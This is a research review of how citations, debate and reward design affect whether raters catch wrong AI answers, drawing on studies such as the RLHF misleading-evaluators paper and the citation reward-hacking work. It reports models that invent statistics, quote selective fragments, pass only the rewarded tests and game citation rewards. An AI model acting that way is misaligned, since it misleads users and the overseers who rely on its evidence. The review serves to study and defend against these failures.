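| Judge overlooked a clear argument or piece of evidence | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| Judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest advocate | – | – | 52% | 74% |
| Right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations | – | 26% | – | 5% |
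| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% | 8% | 4% |

In the debates that Khan and colleagues examined, the honest debater often failed to quote a sentence in the story that proved the right answer or refuted the opponent, and sometimes repeated an old quotation instead. This suggests that a system that attaches evidence should put more effort into finding the decisive passage than into writing a persuasive explanation around a mediocre one.

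With a single advocate, the decisive passage stayed hidden because an advocate of the wrong answer could quote plausible sentences and avoid those that would disprove it, even under questioning. As in the economic models, the advocate's silence about contrary evidence was hard for the judge to interpret, since an honest advocate also has none to show. Such omissions were by far the most common cause of error in both studies when judges had only one advocate and that advocate was wrong.

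The percentages from the New York study are based on about 25 wrong verdicts in each column, so differences of a few points mean little. The causes assigned to the errors also depend on how the researchers interpreted each session. But in both studies, most errors involved evidence that existed but never reached the judge.

Some answers cannot be quoted. Khan and colleagues found that, among the debates that went wrong, the right answer was hard to show by quotation in 26% and required a large inference in 14%. Their questions were already hard to settle by quotation, because both teams had left out those that a sentence or so of context could answer. A wrong answer supported by a quotable sentence has an advantage over a right answer that depends on events throughout the story, much as "wings" did over the truth in GopherCite's answer about Red Bull.

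### Whether the arguments add anything to the quotations

The New York and GPT-4-Turbo studies found that debate helps, while the two earlier ones found that arguments do not, probably in large part because the judges had different access to the story. Judges who have 90 seconds or five minutes to search the story can largely ignore the advocates, whereas judges without it depend on them completely. Michael and colleagues also point out that their debates could always go on for another round, so a debater could always respond to a lie, and that judges could ask for clarification. Asking questions seems less important, since it made no difference to the judges of the GPT-4-Turbo debates.

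The studies also measured different things. Parrish and colleagues measured the effect of adding arguments when judges already had excerpts from both sides. The later teams compared judges who heard from two advocates with judges who heard from one, which changes the quotations as well as the arguments. Neither of those teams tested people who saw both sides' quotations without arguments, so their ten-point gains could come from the opponent's reasoning or from the extra quotations that the first side would have left out.

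In an additional test by Khan and colleagues, which used only an LLM judge, GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate when it saw quotations alone. Adding arguments made it less accurate, and arguments without quotations were the least useful, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find bare quotations unnatural to read. A format that shows raters the best passages from each side, with as little commentary as possible, would be worth testing on people.

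Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to other tasks with LLM judges, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest Google model in their study, as the advocate. On questions about an article that only the advocates could see, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single advocate or answering without help, except for the weakest judge, which did no better after a debate than without help. All of the judges, including the weakest, did best when they were given the article itself, so quotations are a substitute for reading the source when reading it is impossible or too slow. The researchers suspect that verified quotations, rather than the exchange of arguments, account for most of the accuracy on QuALITY.

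They also had the single advocate argue for the answer the model chose, instead of a randomly assigned one. On the questions with an article, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with one advocate than with two. But when the model chose wrongly, judges caught the mistake far more often if a second advocate argued against the model's answer.

The human results from New York allow a similar comparison. If a single advocate is right in a share *q* of cases, judges with one advocate do better overall than judges with two when

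88*q* + 60(1 − *q*) > 84,

which requires *q* to be above about 86%. The calculation is rough, because it uses the implied figure of 88% and assumes that judges would be equally suspicious of an advocate who was usually right. An opponent can thus lower average accuracy when a model is reliable and still be valuable for training, where the remaining errors matter most.

These results all come from models that date from 2024 or earlier. Later models might be better at finding the decisive passage and at steering a judge away from it.

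### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the stories had no prior opinion, but raters of real claims usually do. Two recent studies examine what difference this makes.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. The researchers recruited both judges who accepted the scientific consensus and judges who were sceptical of it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI systems, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after an exchange with a single AI advocate. The ten-point difference in final accuracy (p < 0.01) happens to match the one on fictional stories. Judges who accepted the consensus benefited most.

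Single advocates also distorted these judges' sense of their own reliability more than debates did. Among those who accepted the consensus, judges who were wrong both before and after the exchange gained about twice as much confidence from a single advocate as from a debate (20.0% compared with 9.9%). A developer who gives more weight to confident ratings would therefore give more weight to some of the mistakes.

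The 2025 result concerns people, and LLM judges may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave LLM judges correct or mistaken beliefs beforehand. Debate hardly changed their average accuracy because it made them firmer in what they already believed. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with mostly correct beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with mostly mistaken beliefs. A single advocate had the opposite effect, with the first group falling from 92% to 75% and the second rising from 11% to 21%. Developers who want to replace human raters with models therefore cannot assume that a format that helps people will correct a model's mistaken beliefs.

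### From a closed story to the open web

The text is the final authority on a question about a story. If the narrator states that the ship returned to the Moon, then it did, so asking whether a passage supports an answer is almost the same as asking whether the answer is true. The main exceptions are passages in which a character lies or guesses, and passages that the advocate has taken out of context.

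On the web, a real quotation can still support a wrong answer. In the road-bridge example, the two advocates could quote different weight limits from real pages, and the judge would have to find out which was current. None of the QuALITY experiments required this kind of decision, so their accuracy figures do not measure how well raters would make it. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent an alternative story in which the wrong answer was correct, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell. On the web, a debater could do the same by quoting a page written to deceive, and the quotations would pass every check.

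A story of about 28,000 characters is also short enough to search completely, and both advocates have the full text, so the opponent could find any sentence that contradicts a claim. Even so, the honest side often failed to find or use such a sentence. On the web, the contradicting sentence may be on a page that neither side's search returned, so an opponent's silence is weaker evidence that nothing contradicts the claim. Judges in the New York study could also see all the quotations in story order, which helped them understand how the quotations fit together. Passages from unrelated web pages have no common order.

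The experiments also simplify the question by offering two answers, one of which the researchers have verified. In practice, a rater may face a claim that is ambiguous or half true, or two answers that are both wrong. Some knowledge is also hard to support with quotations because it comes from many examples, such as an expert's sense of what usually works. Michael and colleagues note that their debates settled questions with a few short passages, and that debaters might not be able to justify this kind of knowledge so briefly.

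Unlike judges without the story, raters on the web can often open the page a quotation comes from. Parrish and colleagues came closer to this situation in the conditions that let judges click from an excerpt to its context. The gain there was smaller than in the debates, but it came from excerpts alone and depended on having excerpts for both answers. If a model quotes evidence only for the answer it has given, the rater has to find the evidence for any other answer.

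## When models are trained to win raters' approval

Unlike the advocates in the debate experiments, a model trained on raters' judgments has no instructions to convince a judge, but WebGPT's designers warned that training could still teach it to persuade. To find out whether this happens, researchers can ask the model questions with known answers before and after training, and compare the ratings.

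### Comparing approval before and after

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, both before and after training. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of 100 correct answers | 70 | 90 |
| Approved, out of 100 incorrect answers | 30 | 60 |
| Approved, out of all 200 answers | 100 (50%) | 150 (75%) |
| Share of approved answers that are correct | 70% | 60% |

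A developer who tracks only overall approval sees it climb from 50% to 75% and may conclude that the model has improved. But the model is right no more often than before, and an approved answer is now less likely to be correct. If *c* is the share of answers that are correct, *T* the approval rate for correct answers and *F* the approval rate for incorrect ones, then

share of approved answers that are correct = *cT* / (*cT* + (1 − *c*)*F*).

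For a fixed *c*, this share depends only on the ratio *T*/*F*, which falls from 2.33 to 1.5 in the example. Both approval rates rose, as they do with persuasive support. With verifiable support, approval might instead have risen to 90% for correct answers and fallen to 20% for incorrect ones, and 82% of approved answers would be correct.

Training can also change *c*. If the model in the table had improved until 70% of its answers were correct, 78% of approved answers would be correct, even if raters approved 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Users would be better off, although raters had become worse at telling right from wrong. The errors that remain after training may also be on harder questions, where raters would make more mistakes anyway. Researchers can allow for this by comparing approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

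### Approval of wrong answers about stories

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset in the debate experiments, with passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. A seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice.

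The researchers trained this model by reinforcement learning in two experiments. In one, the reward model had learned from the judgments that Khan and colleagues collected on arguments about stories. In the other, it had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models and say which they prefer.

The 35 evaluators came from the freelance website Upwork and were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The researchers had first hired 45 people and dropped those who did badly in a trial, especially those who simply agreed with the model. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the passage on the screen beside the model's argument. They rated, in steps of 25%, how confident they were that the answer was correct, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect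 one. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| | Reward from judgments about stories | Reward from Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overall approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The model's accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. The sampling procedure implies roughly 100 such questions in each experiment, which makes each increase uncertain by about 14 points either way. In both experiments, more than 70% of the evaluators made more errors on the trained model's answers (p = 0.003). They used the full three minutes for both versions, so reduced effort is unlikely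 to explain the increase.

The first two rows also indicate what happened to approval of correct answers. If half of the answers are correct, overall approval is *A* = (*T* + *F*)/2 and the error rate is *E* = (1 − *T* + *F*)/2. Subtracting and adding these gives

*A* − *E* = *T* − ½ and *A* + *E* = *F* + ½.

With the Chatbot Arena reward, *T* therefore rose by about 2 points and *F* by about 17. With the reward from judgments about stories, *T* fell by about 10 points and *F* rose by about 22. These are estimates because the model's accuracy was close to 50%, not exactly 50%. They suggest that the extra approval went almost entirely to wrong answers.

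To check whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for choosing the correct answer. Its accuracy rose, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Because this reward did not depend on the quality of the model's explanations, its arguments became less convincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

### Invented statistics and well-chosen fragments

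Some of the arguments that persuaded evaluators contained invented evidence. When asked what redirecting money to open-access journals would do, the trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would receive more funds, and supported it with what looked like quotations about economic studies. According to one of them, open access would increase Australia's GDP by $25.8 million a year. Wen and colleagues classify the statistics as fabricated, but an evaluator agreed with the answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also invented evidence before reinforcement learning, but evaluators sometimes found that evidence nonsensical or irrelevant.

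Other arguments used fragments of the passage. One question was whether the Belphins, beings in a story, are robots (the correct answer) or an alien race. Before reinforcement learning, the model argued for an alien race with a fragment that an evaluator recognized as irrelevant. Afterwards, it quoted a speech that mentions a place "beyond the stars", and the evaluator wrote that the argument provided the evidence needed. But robots can also come from beyond the stars, so the quotation is weak evidence for an alien race.

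Evaluators could have caught both kinds of error because the passage was on screen, but three minutes is far too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. To expose an invented quotation, an evaluator has to search the whole passage and confirm that the quotation isn't there. Software could have done this instantly, but the interface did not label quotations as verified or unverified. A label would not have helped in the Belphins case, because the evaluator needed a different part of the story and could not tell from the quotation where to look.

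A parallel experiment with programming shows that evidence evaluators produce themselves can also mislead them. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests. Training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in a larger set. After training, evaluators approved 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. One program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

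### What the model and the reward model could see

Wen and colleagues presented their results as the unintended effect of a standard training procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During reinforcement learning, both reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

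The answering model also didn't see most of the story, because the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model in this position can rarely raise its reward by finding the right answer, but it can still do so by writing better arguments.

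Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full story available to both models. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They also changed the reward model's instructions to include labels for verified and unverified quotations. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training (an appendix gives 36% to 70%). When they kept the other changes but removed the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance. The model learned to answer correctly once it had the full story and a reward model that could check its answers.

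This is good evidence that the original setup favoured persuasion, but it does not show how human evaluators would have responded to the corrected model. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study and did not retest the reward based on judgments about stories. They also defined the problem as reward rising while accuracy falls. A model could avoid that pattern and still write more convincing arguments for its wrong answers, which would show up only if approval rates were measured separately for right and wrong answers.

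The original team replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to read long articles, and that they had never rewarded the model for deceiving people. They also argued that shortened inputs are common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these limits. Its appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them, but the main text gives readers little reason to suspect that most questions were unanswerable during training.

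The rise in wrongly approved answers that Wen and colleagues measured still holds for the models they trained. Arguments that a model rewarded without having the story also convinced people who had the story. How often ordinary training has this effect is not yet known. Chandna and colleagues consider the effect sizes inflated but accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

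### Rewarding citations directly

Developers can also reward citations themselves, and the result depends on what the reward checks. If raters or reward models give higher scores to any answer with sources, an invented reference earns as much as a real one. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in openly available models, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The study compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions that had also gone through post-training, which is further training on instructions or preferences. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in the base models and 56.7% in the post-trained versions.

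Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 points between the two changes. The difference shrank to 41.5 points when Naboulsi added three more models, including a base model that fabricated more when asked for citations. Asking for a longer answer did not have as large an effect. Naboulsi also built a scorer that used only surface features of citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

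None of this shows that rewards caused the fabrication. A model that has learned to follow instructions may supply citations when asked, even if nobody rewarded a fake one. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but the data did not show this. The paper's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because a proper test would have to change the reward during training.

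A stricter reward can require that a search agent, a model trained to look things up over many steps, retrieved what it cites. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward before using it for training. In records of finished searches, they replaced a citation with one to a real passage that the agent had never retrieved. The original reward included a small penalty for this, but in 4.3% of cases the altered record still scored at least as well as the unaltered one. The share rose to 6.7% when they picked the most favourable of up to eight replacements. A heavier penalty eliminated all of these cases.

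Adding still more penalties brought some of them back. One of these penalized citations that did not match the dataset's own list of supporting passages. If the honest record already had that penalty, the replacement could remove it and gain more than it lost. Adding checks can therefore make the scoring easier to exploit.

Liu and colleagues then trained one agent with the original reward and one with the heavier penalty. With the heavier penalty, citation precision (the share of citations that were relevant) rose by 2.0 points, and the share of needed passages that the agent cited rose by 1.5 points. But only 18 of the 58,368 search records from training contained the violation, so the penalty rarely applied. They ran the training only once for each reward, so the small gains could also reflect chance differences between runs. An agent can also retrieve and cite a passage that does not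 support its answer and still pass the check.

### Rewarding support, and how agents exploited the reward

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that does check for support. Search agents usually train on complicated questions with short, known answers, and receive a reward only for the right answer. An agent can earn it by guessing or by ignoring half of the question. Zhang's team therefore had a language model break each question into simple statements that a complete solution must establish.

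Suppose the question is which composer was born in the city where the architect of a certain opera house died. The statements are that the architect designed the opera house, that he died in the city, and that the composer was born there. An LLM judge then checks the agent's final response in three steps.

1. It checks whether the response names the people and places in each statement.
2. It reads the text that the agent retrieved from its cited pages and decides whether it fully supports each statement.
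3. It counts a supported statement only if other supported statements connect it to the final answer.

Let *s* be the share of statements that pass all three steps, and *s*_max the highest share among the agent's eight attempts at the same question. A wrong answer receives no reward. A correct answer receives

0.7 + 0.3 × *s* / *s*_max.

A correct attempt that establishes 40% of the statements receives a reward of 0.85 if the best attempt establishes 80%. Most of the reward is for answering correctly, and the rest is for supporting the answer.

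The table compares versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent on questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Solving a question required about ten statements on average.

| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported by cited pages | Supported statements connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
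| Reward for correct answers and supported statements | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the agent's evidence worse. Adding the reward for support improved the evidence, though only about half of the needed statements ended up both supported and connected to the answer. The agent also answered more questions correctly. When allowed long searches, it scored 24.8% on BrowseComp, compared with 18.9% when rewarded only for correct answers and 20.5% before reinforcement learning.

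The gain in accuracy is the more convincing result because it was measured against known answers. The figures for support come from the same kind of check that the agent had trained to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human assessments on 95.1% of 164 statements, but these statements came from an agent that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Agreement could be lower for an agent that has learned what the judge accepts. No human raters approved or rejected the answers, so the study did not test whether better citations would have helped people catch the wrong ones.

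The researchers also counted no more than 20 cited pages per answer, to keep the agent from padding its answers with citations. The judge reads all the cited pages together, so the agent isn't penalized for citing an irrelevant page, and an extra page might happen to support a claim.

When the researchers removed the third step from the check, agents learned to exploit its absence by naming people and places that satisfied individual statements but had nothing to do with the final answer. In the example, an agent that guessed the right composer could earn credit for a valid citation of where the architect died, with no evidence that the composer was born there. For a smaller agent with four billion parameters, accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1% without the third step.

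Giving the smaller agent credit for supported statements even when its answer was wrong did more damage, reducing accuracy to 13.3%, below the 14.1% it had before reinforcement learning. This form of training compares each attempt with others at the same question. If few of them are correct, a wrong answer with good citations can score above average, and the agent then learns to produce more like it. Zhang and colleagues could withhold the reward from wrong answers because they knew the right ones in advance, but developers who rely on raters' judgments usually don't have that information.

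## What citations do to preference and trust

Preference data usually doesn't include correct answers, so if people prefer answers with citations, the reward model learns to score citations highly. That would do little harm if people opened the sources and rejected the bad ones, but most people don't open most links.

Preference is which of two answers a person chooses, and trust is how much the person believes an answer. Both can show whether people respond differently to good and bad citations, though neither measures accuracy. If irrelevant citations raise preference as much as supporting ones, people are responding to the presence of a citation rather than the content of the source.

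### Votes from volunteers

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied people who were asking their own questions. From 18 March to 8 May 2025 they ran a search section on the Chatbot Arena website, where visitors typed a question, received answers from two anonymous models, nearly always with web search, and could vote for one. They collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact, and the rest asked for things like recommendations, explanations and analysis.

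To find out what went with winning, the researchers used the same formula that turns rewards into preferences, with extra terms for the features of the answers:

r_A − r_B = (s_A − s_B) + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

*s* is the general strength of the model that wrote the answer, each *d* is the normalized difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and each β is a coefficient estimated from the votes. A positive β means that answers with more of the feature won more often than expected from their models' strength. The last column of the table shows each coefficient as a win rate for two otherwise equal answers.

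| Feature | Coefficient | Win rate with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Citations that are irrelevant to their claims | 0.273 | 56.8% |

The last two rows come from a smaller sample of about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer in this sample into claims, compared each claim with the page cited for it, and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

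Some of the irrelevant citations would have been hard to catch. Miroyan and colleagues found that some pointed to pages on a neighbouring topic and some involved connections the model had made up, but others were attached to claims that went slightly beyond what the cited page stated. A user could skim such a page and believe it supported the claim.

The type of source also mattered a little. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did better than expected, with coefficients between 0.057 and 0.073, and answers that cited Wikipedia did worse (−0.071). From the rejected answers, the researchers concluded that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date, for example when a user asked for sports news. Users can therefore be sensible to prefer other sources because they are more useful, but this doesn't make a blog more reliable than an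 encyclopedia.

### What a correlation in votes can show

Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, and there are other plausible explanations for the results. A model that reads more pages has more to cite and also more to say. The model sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when it could take in a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount. Users may have liked the extra information and hardly noticed the extra citations. Longer answers also contain more cited claims of every kind, so a preference for length could raise both citation coefficients unless the regression controls for it. Reasoning models cited fewer sources than comparable models but still took the top three places, so citations were not the main thing users wanted.

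The votes are also a selective sample. Only about half of the conversations received a vote, and the voters had chosen to visit a website for comparing models. The votes were not random, though. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The team also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search. In the general section of the website, where the team hid the search version's citations, users preferred the search version 143 times and the plain version 156 times, with 245 ties. In the search section, where citations were visible, users preferred search models 126 times and the plain version 90 times, with 99 ties. The visible citations may not explain the change, because the questions and the opposing models also differed.

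A reward model learns whatever predicts the votes, even if it isn't what voters liked. If irrelevant citations pleased no one but tended to appear in fuller answers, the reward model could still learn to score them highly. A model trained with that reward could then raise its score by adding irrelevant citations without giving a fuller answer. A developer who trains on votes of this kind needs some comparisons in which only the quality of the evidence differs, like those GopherCite's designers constructed.

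### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, got a different result from people who use citations in their work. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a platform where 102 researchers judged pairs of AI-written answers to scientific questions, and 169 comparisons from the ResearchQA dataset, made by 31 annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them. Both groups had access to the cited sources.

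The analysis separates two features that are easy to confuse. Citation count is the number of citations in an answer. Citation diversity measures how evenly the citations spread over different sources:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites one paper eight times has a diversity of 0. If it cites four papers twice each, its diversity is 2, and if it cites eight papers once each, its diversity is 3. The count is eight every time.

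Researchers on SciArena tended to prefer answers that drew on more sources but had fewer citations overall. A lead of one standard deviation in source diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning (95% interval 0.1 to 3.5), though this effect is only just distinguishable from zero. The same lead in citation count was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance (1.8 to 5.3).

The ResearchQA annotators showed the same pattern more strongly, at 11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for count. These estimates are rough because they come from only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models, and the interval for citation count runs from almost −13 to just below zero. ResearchQA answers also end with a reference list, and sometimes a citation number in the text had no entry in the list, or an entry had no number in the text. Answers with more of these mismatches were 10.1 points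 less likely to win. Annotators can spot a mismatch without opening any source, so the penalty shows that they paid attention to the references, but not necessarily to what the sources contain.

### Why the two results differ

Expertise is a plausible explanation. A researcher who knows the field may be irritated by six citations after a commonplace statement, while a layperson may find them reassuring. But no one has had both groups judge the same answers, and the two projects differ in many other ways.

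Access to the sources is a weaker explanation. People who could open a paper may not have done so, and neither analysis includes a record of what they read. If access mattered because researchers were checking the sources, we would also expect them to reject answers with irrelevant citations. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether citations supported the claims they were attached to, so their results don't show that researchers would have been better than the volunteers at spotting irrelevant ones.

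How the answers were produced probably matters more. On SciArena, both models in a comparison wrote from the same retrieved documents, so an answer with more citations did not come from more searching. In Search Arena, each model did its own search, so more citations could indicate better material. Hou and colleagues also controlled for length, for how much of an answer's content was missing from the other answer, and for which models wrote the two answers. Length made no significant difference to the researchers on SciArena, but on ResearchQA an answer that was longer by one standard deviation gained 21.4 points.

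The two projects' results may also conflict less than they seem to, because "more citations" can mean more sources or more citations of the same sources. Miroyan's team describe their main measure as the number of cited *sources*. Suppose one answer cites eight sources once each and another cites the same eight twice each. Both answers score eight on that measure. In the SciArena analysis, both have a diversity of 3, but the first has eight citations and the second has sixteen, and the analysis predicts that researchers will prefer the first. Both sets of results would make sense if people like more sources but dislike repeated citations. The Search Arena data are public, so anyone could test this by calculating diversity and citation count separately for the answers the volunteers voted on.

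Given this clash, anyone collecting ratings should be wary of applying a finding about citations from one group of raters to another. A reward model trained on the volunteers' votes could lead a system to cite more, and one trained on the researchers' votes could lead it to cite less, but neither would necessarily improve the citations. Most projects leave annotators to decide what counts as a good citation, so Hou and colleagues recommend giving them explicit criteria and tools that bring up the relevant passage of a source.

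### The habits of LLM judges

Developers often use language models as judges because experts are expensive. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to three general-purpose models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and to Skywork, a model specially trained as a judge. They told the judges to consider "appropriate use of citations", among other things, but the judges could not look at the sources. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning on SciArena, in percentage points, for a lead of one standard deviation.

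| Judge | Citation diversity | Citation count | Length | Content missing from the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

All four judges rewarded diversity about three or four times as strongly as the researchers did, although the judges could not check the quality of the sources. They disagreed about citation count. Skywork penalized extra citations far more than people did, and Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference. A developer who replaced the researchers with Gemma would reward longer answers, which the researchers did not do, and one who chose Skywork would heavily penalize citations.

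On ResearchQA, none of the four showed the researchers' dislike of mismatched references. This failure is surprising because the text they were given contained everything needed to notice a mismatch.

In a further experiment, the team damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair and left everything else unchanged. Shuffling the words in the titles, or replacing the publication years with future years or wrong past ones, made all four judges less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Every judge reacted more to wrong past years than to future ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a judge checking for impossible details. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title pointed to another paper on the list, is the most serious of the four kinds of damage for a reader who wants to check a claim. Yet it made the judges only 2 to 4 points less likely to choose the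 answer, and the change was significant for only two of them.

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already altered answers in several ways, including adding fake references, and found that human and LLM judges were both vulnerable to such alterations, in varying degrees. Adding a fake reference tests whether a judge gives credit for the look of authority. The other experiment, which damages a real reference, tests whether the judge notices that something is wrong, so a judge can fail the first test and still pass the second.

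An LLM judge that assesses citations should therefore receive the cited text or a tool for fetching it. Overall agreement with human raters is not enough for choosing a judge, because two judges with the same agreement rate can have opposite biases. Developers can run the same kind of regression on a candidate judge before using it.

### Random citations

Correlations don't show whether citations cause people to think better of an answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* by assigning citations at random. Each of their 303 participants put ten questions of their own to a website, which replied with up to three sentences from ChatGPT and, depending on the participant's group, zero, one or five citations. Some participants were shown the top Google results for the reply, while others were shown unrelated pages that the website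 had found for earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each reply from 1 to 10.

Replies without citations received an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for replies with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that controlled for age, education and similar characteristics, relevant citations added 0.39 points to the rating, and replies with random citations were rated 0.27 points lower than replies with relevant ones.

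Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. Random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points over no citations (0.39 minus 0.27). Judging by the number of ratings and their spread, the standard error of that gain is about 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because the regression treats ten ratings from the same person as if they came from ten people. The evidence is clearer that people trusted relevant citations more than random ones, so at least some of them noticed the difference.

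Participants rarely checked the citations. To see the address of a cited page, they had to move the mouse over its number, and they did so for 193 of the 1,976 replies that had citations, or just under 10%. Even this overstates the checking, since an address shows which website a page is on but little about what the page contains. Participants with five citations were more likely to check at least once (59 of 101) than those with one (24 of 96).

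Participants reported lower trust in replies whose citations they checked. The researchers had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust people is to stop monitoring them. On that view, participants check because they already doubt the reply. They might also lower their rating after checking and finding an irrelevant citation. The experiment did not assign anyone to check, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. However, participants who had checked a random citation did not trust the next few replies significantly less.

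A developer could test raters by mixing a few answers with random, unrelated citations into their normal work and seeing whether ratings fall. Raters whose scores stay the same are not using the evidence, and their other judgments about cited answers deserve less weight. The low rate of checking is also a reason to show the relevant passage on the screen rather than only a citation number.

### Links that lead nowhere

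Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 participants chosen to resemble the US adult population. Everyone read answers to the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The answers came from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable links, and another of 814 saw the same text without links. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy the answer was on a seven-point scale, and trust was the average of these five ratings.

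Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Both effects are small. The gain in trust is about 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with about 4% for relevant citations in the experiment by Ding's team. The effects of links are also less certain than the paper's standard errors imply. When the researchers reshuffled the group assignments 500 times to see how often chance would produce gains this large, the p-values were 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing.

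To test the effect of bad links, the researchers replaced one link in some answers. In five of the questions the replacement was broken or invalid, and in two it worked but led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval extends down to about −0.05, so even the largest plausible drop would cancel only half of the gain from adding links.

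Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. Their experiment tested a narrower claim, because the invalid links appeared alongside others that were left unchanged. A participant might reasonably disregard one dead link among several good ones. The experiment does not show how people would respond if every link were invented.

A more troubling case is the summary on how governments fight inflation, which included measures against *deflation*, such as raising government spending and cutting taxes. It linked to an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", and the title alone should have revealed the mistake. Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which links significantly raised trust. This is a single question out of nine, and the researchers did not design it as a test.

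Participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each question and clicked slightly more often. Those whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust it less, even though people spent the most time on the first question. Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree and those who had never worked in the technology industry, so the makeup of a rater pool could change how much raters favor answers with links.

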